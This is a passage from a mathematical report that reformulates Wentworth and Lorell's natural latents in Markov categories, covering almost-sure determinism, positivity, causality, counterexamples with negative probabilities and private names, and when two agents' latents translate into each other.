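| Both copies are 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| The copies disagree | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row makes the process random, so it is not deterministic. But no input from that row ever arrives. For a state p on X, a morphism f : X → Y is *p-almost surely deterministic* if the two sides of the definition are equal almost surely:

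(id ⊗ (copy ∘ f)) ∘ copy ∘ p = (id ⊗ ((f ⊗ f) ∘ copy)) ∘ copy ∘ p.

On finite sets, almost sure determinism requires f(y|x) to be 0 or 1 only where p(x) > 0, so the process in the table qualifies. We can make it deterministic everywhere by having it output 0 whenever the copies disagree, which changes it only where p(x) = 0. A similar change works on standard Borel spaces. The axioms do not obviously guarantee that this is possible in general, so the definitions below use almost sure determinism.

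### The diagram with two copies of Y

Wentworth and Lorell write Y ← X → Y when Y is a function of X. Read as a Bayesian network, the diagram means that X mediates between Y and a second copy of Y. To translate it, let ω be the joint state of X and Y, with marginal p on X. The diagram holds if there are morphisms g1, g2 : X → Y such that

(id ⊗ copy_Y) ∘ ω = (id ⊗ g1 ⊗ g2) ∘ copy³ ∘ p.

Four steps turn this equation into a statement about one morphism.

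1. Discard the last output on both sides. This leaves ω = (id ⊗ g1) ∘ copy ∘ p, so g1 is a conditional of Y given X.
2. Discard the middle output instead. This leaves ω = (id ⊗ g2) ∘ copy ∘ p, so g1 and g2 are equal p-almost surely.
3. Replace g2 with g1 in the original equation. To justify this, take the two expressions for ω, make another copy of X in each, and run g1 on it. Writing f for g1, the right-hand side of the original equation becomes (id ⊗ ((f ⊗ f) ∘ copy)) ∘ copy ∘ p.
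4. Substitute the expression from step 1 into the left-hand side, which becomes (id ⊗ (copy ∘ f)) ∘ copy ∘ p.

Setting these two results equal gives the definition of a p-almost surely deterministic f. Conversely, any such f gives the diagram if we take g1 = g2 = f. So Y ← X → Y holds exactly when an almost surely deterministic morphism produces Y from X. This translation, worked out here, is valid in every Markov category without any assumption about conditionals, because the diagram already supplies g1. In finite probability, Wentworth and Lorell show that the diagram's error equals the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is 0 exactly when such a morphism exists.

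From now on, we use "Y is a function of X" in this sense. A latent Λ is *redundant* over X1 and X2 if it is a function of X1 in the joint state of Λ and X1, and a function of X2 in the joint state of Λ and X2. In the running example, B is redundant, and both functions return the first coordinate. The bit L behind two noisy channels is not redundant. When X1 = 0, the conditional of L given X1 outputs 0 with probability 0.9, so copying its output gives two zeros with probability 0.9, but sampling it twice independently gives two zeros with probability only 0.81.

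In Stoch, whether a latent is redundant can depend on its σ-algebra. In the earlier example, X1 and X2 record the same point, but X2 has an extra event S. The point with only its Borel events is a redundant latent, since the identity map computes it from either observable. Adding S to those events makes the latent non-redundant, because it then has no conditional given X1.

### The step that finite proofs leave out

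Redundancy concerns the latent and one observable at a time. The claims about Alice and Bob involve two latents and two observables together. Their proofs replace a redundant latent with a function of X1 while the other variables are still present, and this replacement needs to be justified.

Let ω be a joint state of X, Y and Z, and suppose that Y is a function f of X in the joint state of X and Y. The hidden step is the conclusion that

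ω(x, y, z) = f(y|x) ω(x, z).

In other words, we can discard Y and recompute it from X without disturbing its relationship to Z.

In finite probability the proof is short. If x has positive probability, f gives probability 1 to a single value of y. Any other value of y has joint probability 0 with x, and so also with x and any z. All of ω(x, z) therefore falls on that single value. If x has probability 0, both sides are 0.

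Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version of this step, which they call the *Dangly Bit Lemma*. If Y ← X → Y holds to within ε bits and a diagram containing X holds to within ε′ bits, then attaching another copy of Y to that diagram as a child of X gives a diagram that holds to within ε + ε′ bits. When both errors are 0, the lemma is the hidden step.

The finite proof depends on the fact that non-negative numbers can add up to 0 only if each of them is 0. The axioms of a Markov category do not guarantee anything like this, and it fails in the earlier category with negative probabilities. Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2023), in *Dilations and information flow axioms in categorical probability*, use essentially the same joint state that lacked a conditional there, with the values of one variable swapped:

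| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Y = 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we discard Z, Y is the constant 0, so Y is a function of any X, even one that carries no information. The hidden step would then imply that Y is also the constant 0 when we keep Z, so the top left entry would be 1. That entry is 1/2, so the hidden step needs an assumption beyond the axioms.

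### Dilations

Each possible assumption restricts what can happen when we add variables to a model. A *dilation* of a morphism p : A → X is a morphism π : A → X ⊗ E that gives back p when E is discarded. Fritz and colleagues call E the environment and describe the dilation as a version of p that may leak information to E.

Mixtures are a simple source of dilations. The distribution (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) on three values is one third of (1/2, 1/2, 0) plus two thirds of (0, 1/2, 1/2), so we can sample from it by first choosing a component and then sampling from that component. If we also record the choice, the result is a dilation whose environment has two values. Fritz and colleagues prove that in a category with conditionals, every dilation of a state arises from a mixture, and that the mixture is unique up to almost sure equality.

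Alice's and Bob's full models are also dilations, because discarding the latent from either model leaves the same state of the observables. Each latent is the environment of its agent's dilation.

### Positivity

A Markov category is *positive* if, whenever g ∘ f is deterministic,

(g ⊗ id) ∘ copy ∘ f = ((g ∘ f) ⊗ f) ∘ copy.

On the left, the process runs once and outputs both its final result and its intermediate value. On the right, the final result comes from one run and the intermediate value from a separate run on a copy of the input. Under the axiom, these two procedures are indistinguishable when the final result involves no randomness.

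Fritz and colleagues prove that positivity is equivalent to a condition on dilations, that a deterministic output cannot be correlated with any other output once the input is given. In symbols, if p : A → X is deterministic and π is a dilation of p with marginal π_E on the environment, then

π = (p ⊗ π_E) ∘ copy.

The table with a negative entry violates this condition, because Y is constant and yet correlated with Z.

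Positivity also affects what "unique up to relabelling" can mean. In a positive category, every invertible morphism is deterministic, so it merely relabels values. With negative probabilities this can fail. A channel that flips a bit with probability 1/3 has the matrix on the left below, and the matrix on the right undoes it:

```
[ 2/3  1/3 ]        [  2  -1 ]
[ 1/3  2/3 ]        [ -1   2 ]
```

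The columns of both matrices sum to 1, so both are morphisms of that category. Two latents could then determine each other's distributions through invertible processes even though neither is a function of the other.

Positivity is close to the hidden step but does not obviously imply it. Positivity is a condition on the outputs of a process given its input, and in a Markov category without conditionals, a joint state of X, Y and Z need not come from any process with X as its input.

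### Causality

The *causality axiom* concerns a sequence of processes. First f produces W, then g produces X from W, and finally either h1 or h2 produces Y from X. Suppose that the choice between h1 and h2 makes no difference to the joint state of X and Y. The axiom requires that it also make no difference when we keep a copy of W. For a finite model that starts from a state f, the axiom is the implication

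if h1(y|x) Σ_w g(x|w) f(w) = h2(y|x) Σ_w g(x|w) f(w) for all x and y,
then h1(y|x) g(x|w) f(w) = h2(y|x) g(x|w) f(w) for all w, x and y.

This holds for ordinary probabilities because we can divide by the sum over w if it is positive, and if it is 0, every term is 0. The name reflects the idea that a choice that affects nothing later should not affect anything earlier.

An equivalent version is easier to apply to latents. Fritz and colleagues distinguish three ways in which two morphisms h1 and h2 can agree on a state p:

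- They give the same output state, so h1 ∘ p = h2 ∘ p.
- They are equal p-almost surely, so they still agree if we keep a copy of the input.
- They are *dilationally equal*, so they still agree in the presence of any environment of any dilation of p.

For a fair coin, the identity and swapping heads and tails agree in the first way only, because comparing the output with a saved copy of the original coin reveals the swap. Dilational equality always implies almost sure equality, because keeping a copy of the input is one way to dilate. Fritz and colleagues prove that the converse holds for all morphisms, including those with inputs, exactly when the category satisfies causality. So under causality, an almost sure equality in one model still holds when any further correlated variables are added.

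### Two proofs of the hidden step

We work out both proofs here, starting from a state ω of X, Y and Z in which Y is a function f of X once we discard Z. Let p be the marginal on X.

**From conditionals.** Let c be a conditional of Z given X and Y. Then

ω(x, y, z) = c(z|x, y) f(y|x) p(x).

The value of Y has two uses on the right, as an output and as an input to c, so the formula involves a copy of it. Since f is almost surely deterministic, two separate runs of f can replace the copied value:

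ω(x, y, z) = f(y|x) · [Σ_y′ c(z|x, y′) f(y′|x) p(x)].

In a general Markov category, the sum stands for feeding the second run of f into c. Discarding the first run leaves the expression in square brackets, which must therefore be ω(x, z), and this gives the hidden step. The proof uses only the conditional of Z given X and Y, so the step can hold for particular variables in a category that lacks other conditionals.

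**From causality.** Let q be the joint state of X and Y, so that ω is a dilation of q with environment Z. Compare the identity on (X, Y) with the process that discards Y and recomputes it by running f on X. To check that they are equal q-almost surely, keep a copy of the original pair. The identity then gives two copies of one run of f, and the other process gives two separate runs on the same X. These agree because f is almost surely deterministic. By causality, the two processes are also dilationally equal, so recomputing Y from X leaves ω, the joint state of X, Y and Z, unchanged.

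This proof doesn't construct a process that produces Z, so it works even when Z has no conditional given the other variables. It applies in Stoch, which Fritz shows satisfies causality. Causality holds there because almost sure equality can be checked one event at a time. If h1(T|x) and h2(T|x) differ for an event T only on a set of x with probability 0, that set still has probability 0 when we add an environment.

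### How the assumptions compare

Fritz had already proved that conditionals imply causality. Fritz and colleagues settle an open question by proving that causality implies positivity. They start with a deterministic composite g ∘ f and run it on two copies of the input. The two outputs always agree, so "keep the first output" and "keep the second" are almost surely equal processes. By causality, the two processes are still interchangeable when the intermediate value of the first run is also recorded. This is exactly the positivity equation, because the first output comes from the same run as the recorded value and the second comes from a separate run. The same argument works when g ∘ f is only almost surely deterministic, which gives an almost sure version of positivity.

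The reverse implication fails, though the counterexample is contrived. Fritz and colleagues replace probabilities with ideals of the ring of numbers m + 2ki, where m and k are integers and i² = −1. An ideal is a non-empty set of ring elements closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. A sum of ideals is zero only if each of them is zero, and a product is zero only if one of its factors is. Ordinary probabilities share these two properties, which are enough for positivity.

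To see causality fail, write (a) for the ideal of all multiples of a, and let s = (2) and t = (2i). Then s² = t² = (4) and st = (4i), which is a different ideal because i is not in the ring. So

s(s + t) = t(s + t), but s · s ≠ t · s.

h1 and h2 appear to agree if they give weights s and t to the same output and their input has total weight s + t, but they differ once an environment splits the input's weight into s and t.

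The finite proof of the hidden step still works in this category, since it uses only the two facts about zero sums and zero products. Causality is therefore sufficient for the hidden step but not necessary. The last column of this table follows from the arguments above:

| Markov category | Conditionals | Causality | Positivity | Hidden step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinStoch, BorelStoch, Gauss, SetMulti | yes | yes | yes | yes |
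| Stoch | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Processes with ideals as probabilities | no | no | yes | yes |
| Processes with negative probabilities | no | no | no | no |

### Private names

Positivity can fail when negative probabilities are allowed, but it also fails in a standard model of probabilistic programming, where every probability is non-negative.

Programs can return functions as well as numbers, so a model of them needs probability distributions over functions. Measurable spaces cannot provide these satisfactorily, because Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no choice of events on the set of measurable yes-or-no functions of a real number makes it measurable to apply a function to an input. *Quasi-Borel spaces* avoid the problem by starting from random elements. Each is a set with a collection of maps from the real line into it, which are the permitted ways of turning a random real number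 into a random element of the set. The collection must satisfy closure conditions, such as containing every constant map. These spaces give a Markov category that agrees with BorelStoch on standard Borel spaces and also contains spaces of functions.

*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (Sabok, Staton and colleagues, 2020) uses this category to study how programs create fresh names, such as identifiers that must differ from all existing ones. It represents a fresh name by a random real number N from a normal distribution, since two such draws almost surely differ. Suppose a program draws N, keeps it secret, and returns the function F that tests whether its input equals N. Someone who receives F but knows nothing about N can try as many inputs as they like, and F will almost surely return false every time.

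The *privacy equation* is stronger, since it requires F to have exactly the same distribution as the function that always returns "no", and trying particular inputs is only one way to examine a function. A test for whether F ever returns "yes" would distinguish the two, but quasi-Borel spaces do not permit that test. A yes-or-no function of a real number corresponds to a Borel set of inputs, and a permitted random function corresponds to a Borel set in the plane, with one vertical slice for each value of the random number. The test would have to identify the values whose slices are non-empty. For some Borel sets in the plane, those values don't form a Borel set, so the test would produce an event with no well-defined probability.

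Sabok and colleagues extend this argument to every permitted test. If a test accepts the constant "no", it must also accept "is the input equal to r?" for all but countably many numbers r. Otherwise the test could be used to separate certain sets of empty and one-point slices, and Howard Becker proved that no Borel set can separate them. A normally distributed N is one of the exceptions with probability 0, so no test can distinguish F from the constant "no".

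The joint state of F and N is not the product of its marginals, even though F alone is deterministic. Applying F to N gives "yes" with probability 1. If the joint state were the product, F would be the constant "no" function and the answer would be "no" with probability 1. This violates positivity, so causality and the existence of conditionals fail too. A conditional of N given F would have to recover the name from F, whose marginal is the constant "no" function and so contains no information about the name.

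The hidden step fails in the same way. Without N, F is a constant, so it is a function of any variable, even one that carries no information. Once N is present, recomputing F as the constant "no" destroys its relationship to N. A latent whose values are functions can therefore pass the redundancy test against each observable and still carry information about a third variable. This puts the first claim about natural latents in doubt here.

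The failure also occurs when names are not random numbers. Fritz and colleagues show that any non-trivial model of fresh names that satisfies the privacy equation gives a Markov category that is not positive. Ian Stark had already built such a model without probabilities. Within quasi-Borel spaces, variables whose values are numbers or finite or infinite sequences of numbers still have conditionals, so the hidden step holds for them.

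## Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The first claim about Alice and Bob is that a mediator Λ determines every redundant latent R. Wentworth and Lorell call this result *Mediator Determines Redund*.

In finite probability, X1 and X2 are independent given any value of Λ that has positive probability, so the value of R computed from X1 is independent of the value computed from X2. These two values are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. R therefore has only one possible value for each such value of Λ.

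### The theorem in a Markov category

The general proof relies on the hidden step from the previous section. That step lets us discard any variable that is a function of X and recompute it from X without affecting any other variable.

**Theorem.** Let ω be a joint state of Λ, R, X1 and X2 in a Markov category where the hidden step holds. Suppose Λ mediates between X1 and X2 through the processes f1 : Λ → X1 and f2 : Λ → X2, and R is both a function g1 of X1 and a function g2 of X2. Then R is a function of Λ, namely g1 ∘ f1.

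The proof, worked out here, has five steps. Let p be the marginal of ω on Λ.

1. Copy R, and call the second copy R′. Since R′ is a function g2 of X2, the hidden step lets us recompute it from X2 while every other variable is present:
 ω(ℓ, r, r′, x1, x2) = g2(r′|x2) ω(ℓ, r, x1, x2).
2. Recompute R from X1 in the same way, with a second use of the hidden step:
 ω(ℓ, r, r′, x1, x2) = g1(r|x1) g2(r′|x2) ω(ℓ, x1, x2).
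3. Discard X1 and X2. This uses only the basic axioms, and leaves
 (id ⊗ copy) ∘ ω_ΛR = (id ⊗ g1 ⊗ g2) ∘ ω_ΛX1X2.
4. Replace ω_ΛX1X2 with the factorisation that defines a mediator:
 (id ⊗ copy) ∘ ω_ΛR = (id ⊗ (g1 ∘ f1) ⊗ (g2 ∘ f2)) ∘ copy³ ∘ p.
5. Read the result as the diagram R ← Λ → R. In every Markov category, as the previous section showed, this diagram means that g1 ∘ f1 is p-almost surely deterministic and produces R from Λ. It also means that g1 ∘ f1 and g2 ∘ f2 are p-almost surely equal.

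Only steps 1 and 2 need an assumption beyond the Markov category axioms, namely causality. Redundancy concerns R and one observable at a time, but the equation in step 3 requires g1(X1) and g2(X2) to be equal copies of R while the mediator is also present. Causality guarantees this because it ensures that an almost sure equality still holds when we add correlated variables. When Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, their bound is the sum of one mediation error and two redundancy errors, and the two redundancy errors correspond to the two uses of causality.

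The theorem therefore holds in every Markov category that satisfies causality, including Stoch. Some conditionals do not exist in Stoch, but this is not a problem because the definition of a mediator already supplies f1 and f2. Causality is not necessary, since the theorem also holds in the category with ideals as probabilities.

In the running example, suppose Bob's latent is the pair (B + U mod 2, U). His process f1 adds the two bits to recover B and outputs (B, U), and g1 then returns the first coordinate. The composite adds Bob's two bits, which is the translation found earlier by inspection. The route through X2 also gives B, because f2 recovers B and pairs it with a fresh bit W, which g2 discards.

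The argument also works in SetMulti, which has no probabilities. Given a possible value of Λ, every possible value of X1 can occur with every possible value of X2. If two possible values of X1 gave different values of R, at least one of those values of R would differ from the value computed from X2, so R could not be redundant.

Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem for any number of observables, but the exact version needs only two. If X1, …, Xn are independent given Λ, then Λ still mediates between any two of them after we discard the rest. The theorem therefore applies whenever R is a function of each of those two.

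### A counterexample with private names

The theorem can fail in quasi-Borel spaces, where the privacy equation hides a random name inside a function. A candidate counterexample, checked here, has these variables:

- The mediator N is a random name, drawn from a normal distribution.
- X1 depends on a fair coin. On heads it is the function "is the input N?", and on tails it is the constant function "no".
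- X2 is always the constant function "no".
- The latent R is a copy of X1.

**N mediates.** The process f1 takes N, tosses the coin and outputs one of the two functions. The process f2 discards N and outputs "no". Together they produce the joint state from separate copies of N, as the definition requires.

**R is redundant.** Once we discard N, the privacy equation gives "is the input N?" the same distribution as the constant "no". Both sides of the coin then give the same distribution, so X1 on its own is the constant "no". Copying a constant gives two constants, so R is a function of X1. The pair (R, X2) also consists of two constants, so R is a function of X2 too.

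**R is not a function of N.** The process that produces R from N is f1, up to almost sure equality. To test whether it is almost surely deterministic, keep a copy of N and apply the resulting functions to it:

| Process | yes, yes | yes, no | no, yes | no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run f1 once and copy its output | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Run f1 twice on copies of N | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The rows differ, so f1 is not almost surely deterministic and the theorem's conclusion fails. This failure depends on the coin, because without it R would be the function "is the input N?", which N determines.

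Negative probabilities allow a smaller example of the same kind. Let X2 be constant, let R be a copy of X1, and give Λ and X1 this joint state:

| | X1 = 0 | X1 = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ = a | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Λ = b | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

X1 alone is the constant 0, so R is redundant. But when Λ = a, R is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, so Λ does not determine R.

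The theorem therefore does not follow from the Markov category axioms alone, even when probabilities are required to be non-negative. The two examples do not show which axiom is the weakest that suffices, because positivity and causality both fail in each. The arguments here do not settle whether positivity alone implies the theorem in every Markov category.

### Uniqueness as a universal property

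Wentworth and Lorell deduce that any two natural latents are isomorphic. Each is both a mediator and redundant, so each determines the other. In a Markov category we can also identify the isomorphism.

Write X for the pair (X1, X2). Let M and R be two latents over X, with joint states μ on X ⊗ M and ρ on X ⊗ R that have the same marginal on X. We call a morphism h : M → R *compatible with the observables* if

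(id_X ⊗ h) ∘ μ = ρ.

Replacing M with the output of h turns the first model into the second. Fritz and colleagues use morphisms like h to make the dilations of a given state into a category, where they identify morphisms that are dilationally equal. Under causality, dilational equality amounts to almost sure equality.

If M is a mediator and R is redundant, there is exactly one compatible morphism from M to R, up to almost sure equality. The proof again uses the hidden step:

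- **Existence.** Add R to the first model by running g1 on a copy of X1. By the hidden step, R then has the joint state ρ with the observables, so it is still redundant. The theorem gives a function h from M to R. Since R is a function of M, we can recompute it from M without disturbing X, which makes h compatible.
- **Uniqueness.** Let k : M → R be any compatible morphism, possibly a random one. Running k on a copy of M adds an R whose joint state with the observables is ρ, so R is a function g1 of X1. By the hidden step, the joint state of all the variables is g1(r|x1) μ(x, m), which does not depend on k. All compatible morphisms therefore give the same joint state of M and R, so they are almost surely equal.

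A natural latent is therefore the *terminal* mediator, because every mediator has an almost surely unique compatible map to it, and the *initial* redundant latent, because it has an almost surely unique compatible map to every redundant latent. Category theorists call this kind of description a *universal property*.

Fritz and colleagues prove a related result about latents in general. If the category has conditionals, a copy of all the observables has an almost surely unique compatible map to every latent. At the other extreme, every latent maps to a constant, since we can discard it. When a natural latent exists, we can therefore arrange the latents in this order:

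copy of (X1, X2) → any mediator → natural latent → any redundant latent → constant.

Any two natural latents have compatible maps to each other, and composing these maps gives a compatible map from each latent to itself. The identity is also such a map, so by uniqueness the composite is almost surely the identity. The two latents are therefore isomorphic in exactly one way that is compatible with the observables.

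In the running example, let Alice's latent be B and Bob's be 1 − B. Both latents are fair bits, so we could match them by leaving the bit alone or by flipping it, and either choice preserves the probabilities. Only the flip is compatible, because leaving the bit alone would give it the wrong relationship to X1. We need the observables to rule out a second match, because knowing that each latent is a function of the other is not enough.

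Wentworth and Lorell expect different systems to converge on natural latents because of the latents' position in this order. A system with limited bandwidth that predicts some observables from others should tend to represent the smallest mediator. A system that must work even when individual inputs are unreliable should tend to track the largest redundant latent. These are informal expectations about how systems develop, and the theorem does not prove them.

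### Probability spaces up to almost sure equality

If we treat almost surely equal maps as the same map, replacing one with another must not change a composite. Fritz studies this by constructing a category of probability spaces from any Markov category that satisfies causality. Its objects are pairs (X, ψ), where ψ is a state on X. A morphism from (X, ψ) to (Y, φ) is a map f with f ∘ ψ = φ, and two such maps count as the same if they are ψ-almost surely equal.

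In any Markov category, replacing f in a composite g ∘ f with an almost surely equal process f′ gives an almost surely equal composite. Replacing g with an almost surely equal g′ is harder. Almost sure equality of g and g′ means that we cannot tell them apart using a saved copy of their input Y. For the composites to be almost surely equal, we must also be unable to tell them apart using a saved copy of the earlier value X. Causality ensures that the first condition implies the second.

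Fritz wrote that he did not know whether composition would still be well defined without causality. The category with ideals as probabilities, which Fritz and colleagues constructed later, gives a case where it is not. The check below, worked out for this report, uses the earlier ideals s = (2) and t = (2i), and the whole ring, written 1, which acts as the number 1 and satisfies s + 1 = t + 1 = 1.

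- ψ gives x1, x2 and x3 the weights s, t and 1.
- f sends x1 and x2 to y1, and sends x3 to y2.
- From y1, g produces z with weight s and z′ with weight 1, while g′ produces z with weight t and z′ with weight 1. From y2, both produce z′.

The value y1 has weight s + t. Since s(s + t) = t(s + t), g and g′ are almost surely equal. But the pair (x1, z) has weight s · s under g ∘ f and t · s under g′ ∘ f. These ideals differ, so the composites are not almost surely equal.

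Wherever the hidden step holds, each mediator has only one compatible map into a redundant latent, so these maps avoid this problem. Natural latents are therefore still unique in the category of ideals, although the general category of probability spaces does not survive.

### The translation theorem, premise by premise

The third claim is that Alice is guaranteed a translation, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if her own mediator is natural. "Bob's latent" may include all the latent variables in his model, so no single variable has to mediate on its own.

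They also apply the theorem to changes in scientific theory. Alice might be a physicist who uses Newtonian gravity, and Bob a later one who uses general relativity. If the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the new theory's latents explain all the interaction between those parts, then the new latents determine the old theory's natural latents over them.

The premises have different roles in the two directions:

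| Premise | Alice's latent is natural, so she has the guarantee | Alice has the guarantee, so her latent is natural |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree on the observables | Carries Alice's functions g1 and g2 into Bob's model | Holds when Bob uses X1 or X2 as his latent |
| Bob's latent is a mediator | Supplies the processes f1 and f2 | Must hold for both X1 and X2 |
| Alice's latent is a mediator | Not needed | Makes her redundant latent natural |

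**From a natural latent to the guarantee.** In Alice's model, g1 and g2 compute her latent from X1 and X2. Each is almost surely deterministic, and their outputs are almost surely equal. These properties depend only on the joint state of the observables, which is the same in Bob's model, so they hold there too. Bob can add Alice's latent to his model by running g1 on a copy of X1. By the theorem, this latent is then a function of his own. This direction needs only the hidden step and holds in Stoch. It works for every redundant latent, whether or not it is also a mediator.

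The result requires agreement on the observables. If Bob believes that the two copies of B in the running example are independent bits, then a constant is a mediator in his model, and nobody can compute B from a constant.

If Bob may use either X1 or X2 as his latent, the guarantee makes Alice's latent a function of each one separately. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it is already a mediator, it is natural.

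This argument needs both X1 and X2 to be mediators, which means each observable must have a conditional given the other. These conditionals exist in FinStoch, BorelStoch, Gauss and SetMulti, so the full theorem holds there. In Stoch they can fail to exist, so the proof does not work in general, though the theorem may still be true.

The statement itself is false here. In the earlier Stoch example, X1 and X2 record the same point of [0, 1], but X2 has an extra event S that is independent of X1. Suppose Alice uses X2 as her latent. The following argument, worked out for this report, shows that X2 is a mediator and that every other mediator determines it.

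1. Let M be any mediator, with processes f1 : M → X1 and f2 : M → X2. For each Borel set T, the point X1 is in T exactly when X2 is.
2. X1 and X2 are independent given M. Independent events can almost surely agree only if their probabilities are both 0 or both 1, so f2(T|m) is 0 or 1 for almost every m.
3. Countably many intervals are enough to locate a point in [0, 1]. For almost every m, f2(·|m) therefore puts all its weight on a single point.
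4. That point is either in S or outside it, so f2(S|m) is also 0 or 1. Hence f2 is almost surely deterministic, and M determines X2.

Alice therefore has the guarantee. But X2 has no conditional given X1, so her latent is not a function of X1 and is not natural. We can rule out this case by adding the premise that each observable has a conditional given the other.

Alice also loses the guarantee under the textbook definition of a mediator, which uses conditional expectations. Under that definition, X1 is always a mediator, so Bob may use it as his latent even though it carries no information about S. The exception thus depends on requiring a mediator to come with processes that generate the observables.

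### Joining the two models

To ask whether Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, we need a joint state that contains both, and their separate models do not provide one. An earlier version of *Natural Latents* by Wentworth and Lorell discusses this problem under the heading "Under Which Model?". Bob can add Alice's latent to his model using her conditional distribution of it given the observables, but this does not specify how the two latents depend on each other once the observables are known.

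The noisy bit shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the earlier model, with latent L and error probability 0.1. We could join the models by treating both latents as the same bit, so that they always agree. We could also make the latents independent given the observables. When X1 and X2 agree, which happens with probability 0.82, each latent matches them with probability 0.405/0.41, or about 0.988. When X1 and X2 differ, each latent is a fair coin flip. The probability that the two latents agree is then

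0.82 · (0.988² + 0.012²) + 0.18 · 0.5 ≈ 0.89.

Both joint states are consistent with the two models, but Alice's latent is a function of Bob's under only one of them.

The earlier paper assumes that the latents are independent given the observables. Wentworth and Lorell note that Alice can always ensure this by replacing her latent with a new sample from its distribution given the observables, using fresh randomness. In a Markov category, resampling requires a conditional of her latent given the observables, which may not exist in Stoch. Resampling also changes what she is talking about, since a resampled L equals the original with probability only about 0.89. Wentworth and Lorell later wrote that an "ugly and confusing caveat" had run through a previous paper, apparently this one, and they moved to deterministic natural latents.

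For those latents there is nothing to choose. If Alice's latent is a function g of the observables, the hidden step implies that every joint state of the two models has the form

g(ℓ_A|x) β(ℓ_B, x),

where β is Bob's state. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point when they observe that the independence condition then holds automatically. The latent does not have to be redundant for this, as a function of X1 and X2 taken together is enough. In the running example, the latent (B, U) has only one possible joint state with any latent of Bob's, even though Alice has no guarantee that it is a function of his.

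In a category with conditionals, Alice's mediator avoids the choice of joint state only if it is a function of the observables. If Bob has a copy of Alice's model, their latents could be the same, or they could be independent given the observables. These two joint states are equal exactly when copying the latent gives the same result as sampling it twice from the observables, which is the definition of the latent being a function of the observables.

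### Objections to the guarantee

The most practical objection is that a translation may exist without anyone being able to find it. Wentworth and Lorell accept this. They say agents who want to communicate can look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents, but must still do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents".

The proof narrows the search by giving the translation as g1 ∘ f1. Alice knows g1, and f1 is the process by which Bob's model generates X1 from his latent. If she can run f1 on a given value of Bob's latent, she can generate an observation and read her own latent from it, without understanding how Bob's latent is organised. She still has to find a set of variables inside Bob that mediates between the observables, and the theorem doesn't help her do that.

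This procedure resembles the human simulator that Christiano, Cotra and Xu warn about. The resemblance is harmless for a redundant latent, because the latent is a function of the observation and reading it from the observation therefore gives the correct answer almost surely. Their problem arises when a thief fools the camera, so that the video does not determine whether the diamond is still there.

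Another objection is that Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. Suppose that in the running example Bob groups the two copies of B into one observable, and U and W into the other. His observables are independent, so a constant is a natural latent for his division. But a constant does not determine B, which is a natural latent for Alice's division. Alice's guarantee therefore fails even though the agents assign the same probability to every configuration of the four bits.

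Wentworth and Lorell assume that agents agree on how to divide the world into observables, and they call this assumption crucial. They usually think of X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, which could give agents a common division, but the mathematics does not require that separation. One can also choose the division to suit the concept. For 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias, they recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, because each half gives a good estimate of the bias and a single roll does not. Choosing the division this way makes natural latents easier to find, but it gives two agents more ways to choose different divisions.

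The most important objection for AI alignment is that people may care about things that no observable determines. Whether the diamond is still there is one example, and whether someone who appears happy is actually suffering may be another. A redundant latent must be a function of two separate observables, so the guarantee does not cover these cases. *Natural Latents* does not answer this objection directly. Its closest remark is that natural latents are the only ones with guaranteed translation "absent further constraints", which leaves open a stronger theorem about a narrower class of models for Bob.

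The paper's example of a gas at equilibrium suggests a partial answer. The observables are the detailed states of two separated regions, and the temperature is approximately a natural latent over them. Nobody measures the position and velocity of every molecule, so the theorem's "observables" only have to be variables that both models contain and to which both give the same joint state, even if no person can see them. Alice could therefore choose two parts of the physical world that each determine whether the diamond is there, and leave the camera out. But she and Bob would then have to agree on what those parts are and how they behave, without being able to check their agreement against the video. This is another case of the ontology identification problem that the guarantee was meant to help with.

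## When a shared latent exists

Alice has a guaranteed translation only if the observables have a natural latent, and many pairs of observables have none. According to Wentworth and Lorell, a natural latent exists in finite probability exactly when there are deterministic functions f1 and f2 such that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and X1 and X2 are independent given this shared value.

### Blocks in the joint table

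Write the joint distribution as a table with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2, leaving out values with probability 0. Now group the rows by f1 and the columns by f2. The constraint forces every non-zero entry into a block where the two labels match. Independence given the label means that inside each block, every entry is its row total times its column total, divided by the block total. This table splits in the required way:

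| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The upper block has total 0.5, row totals 0.3 and 0.2, and column totals 0.2 and 0.3. Independence within the block requires its top left entry to be 0.3 · 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.12, which it is, and the other three entries also fit. The lower block has only one column, so the observables are automatically independent there. The block label is a fair bit that either observable determines, and it is a natural latent.

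The next table has the same row and column totals, and the same zeros, but does not split:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Either observable still determines the block. But y1 has probability 0.6 given x1 and 0.1 given x2, so the block label leaves some correlation unexplained. A finer label cannot split the upper block, because the block has no zeros and a non-zero entry forces its row and column to have the same label.

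The same reasoning gives a general test, which links a row to a column whenever their entry is non-zero and treats each connected group of rows and columns as a block. A natural latent exists exactly when X1 and X2 are independent within every block. No other grouping needs checking, because a redundant label must be constant on each connected group, and a block made of several groups would contain zeros that independence forbids.

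### The common part

Let K be the label of the connected group. Every redundant latent is a function of K, so K is the most informative variable that each observable determines. We call K the *common part* of X1 and X2.

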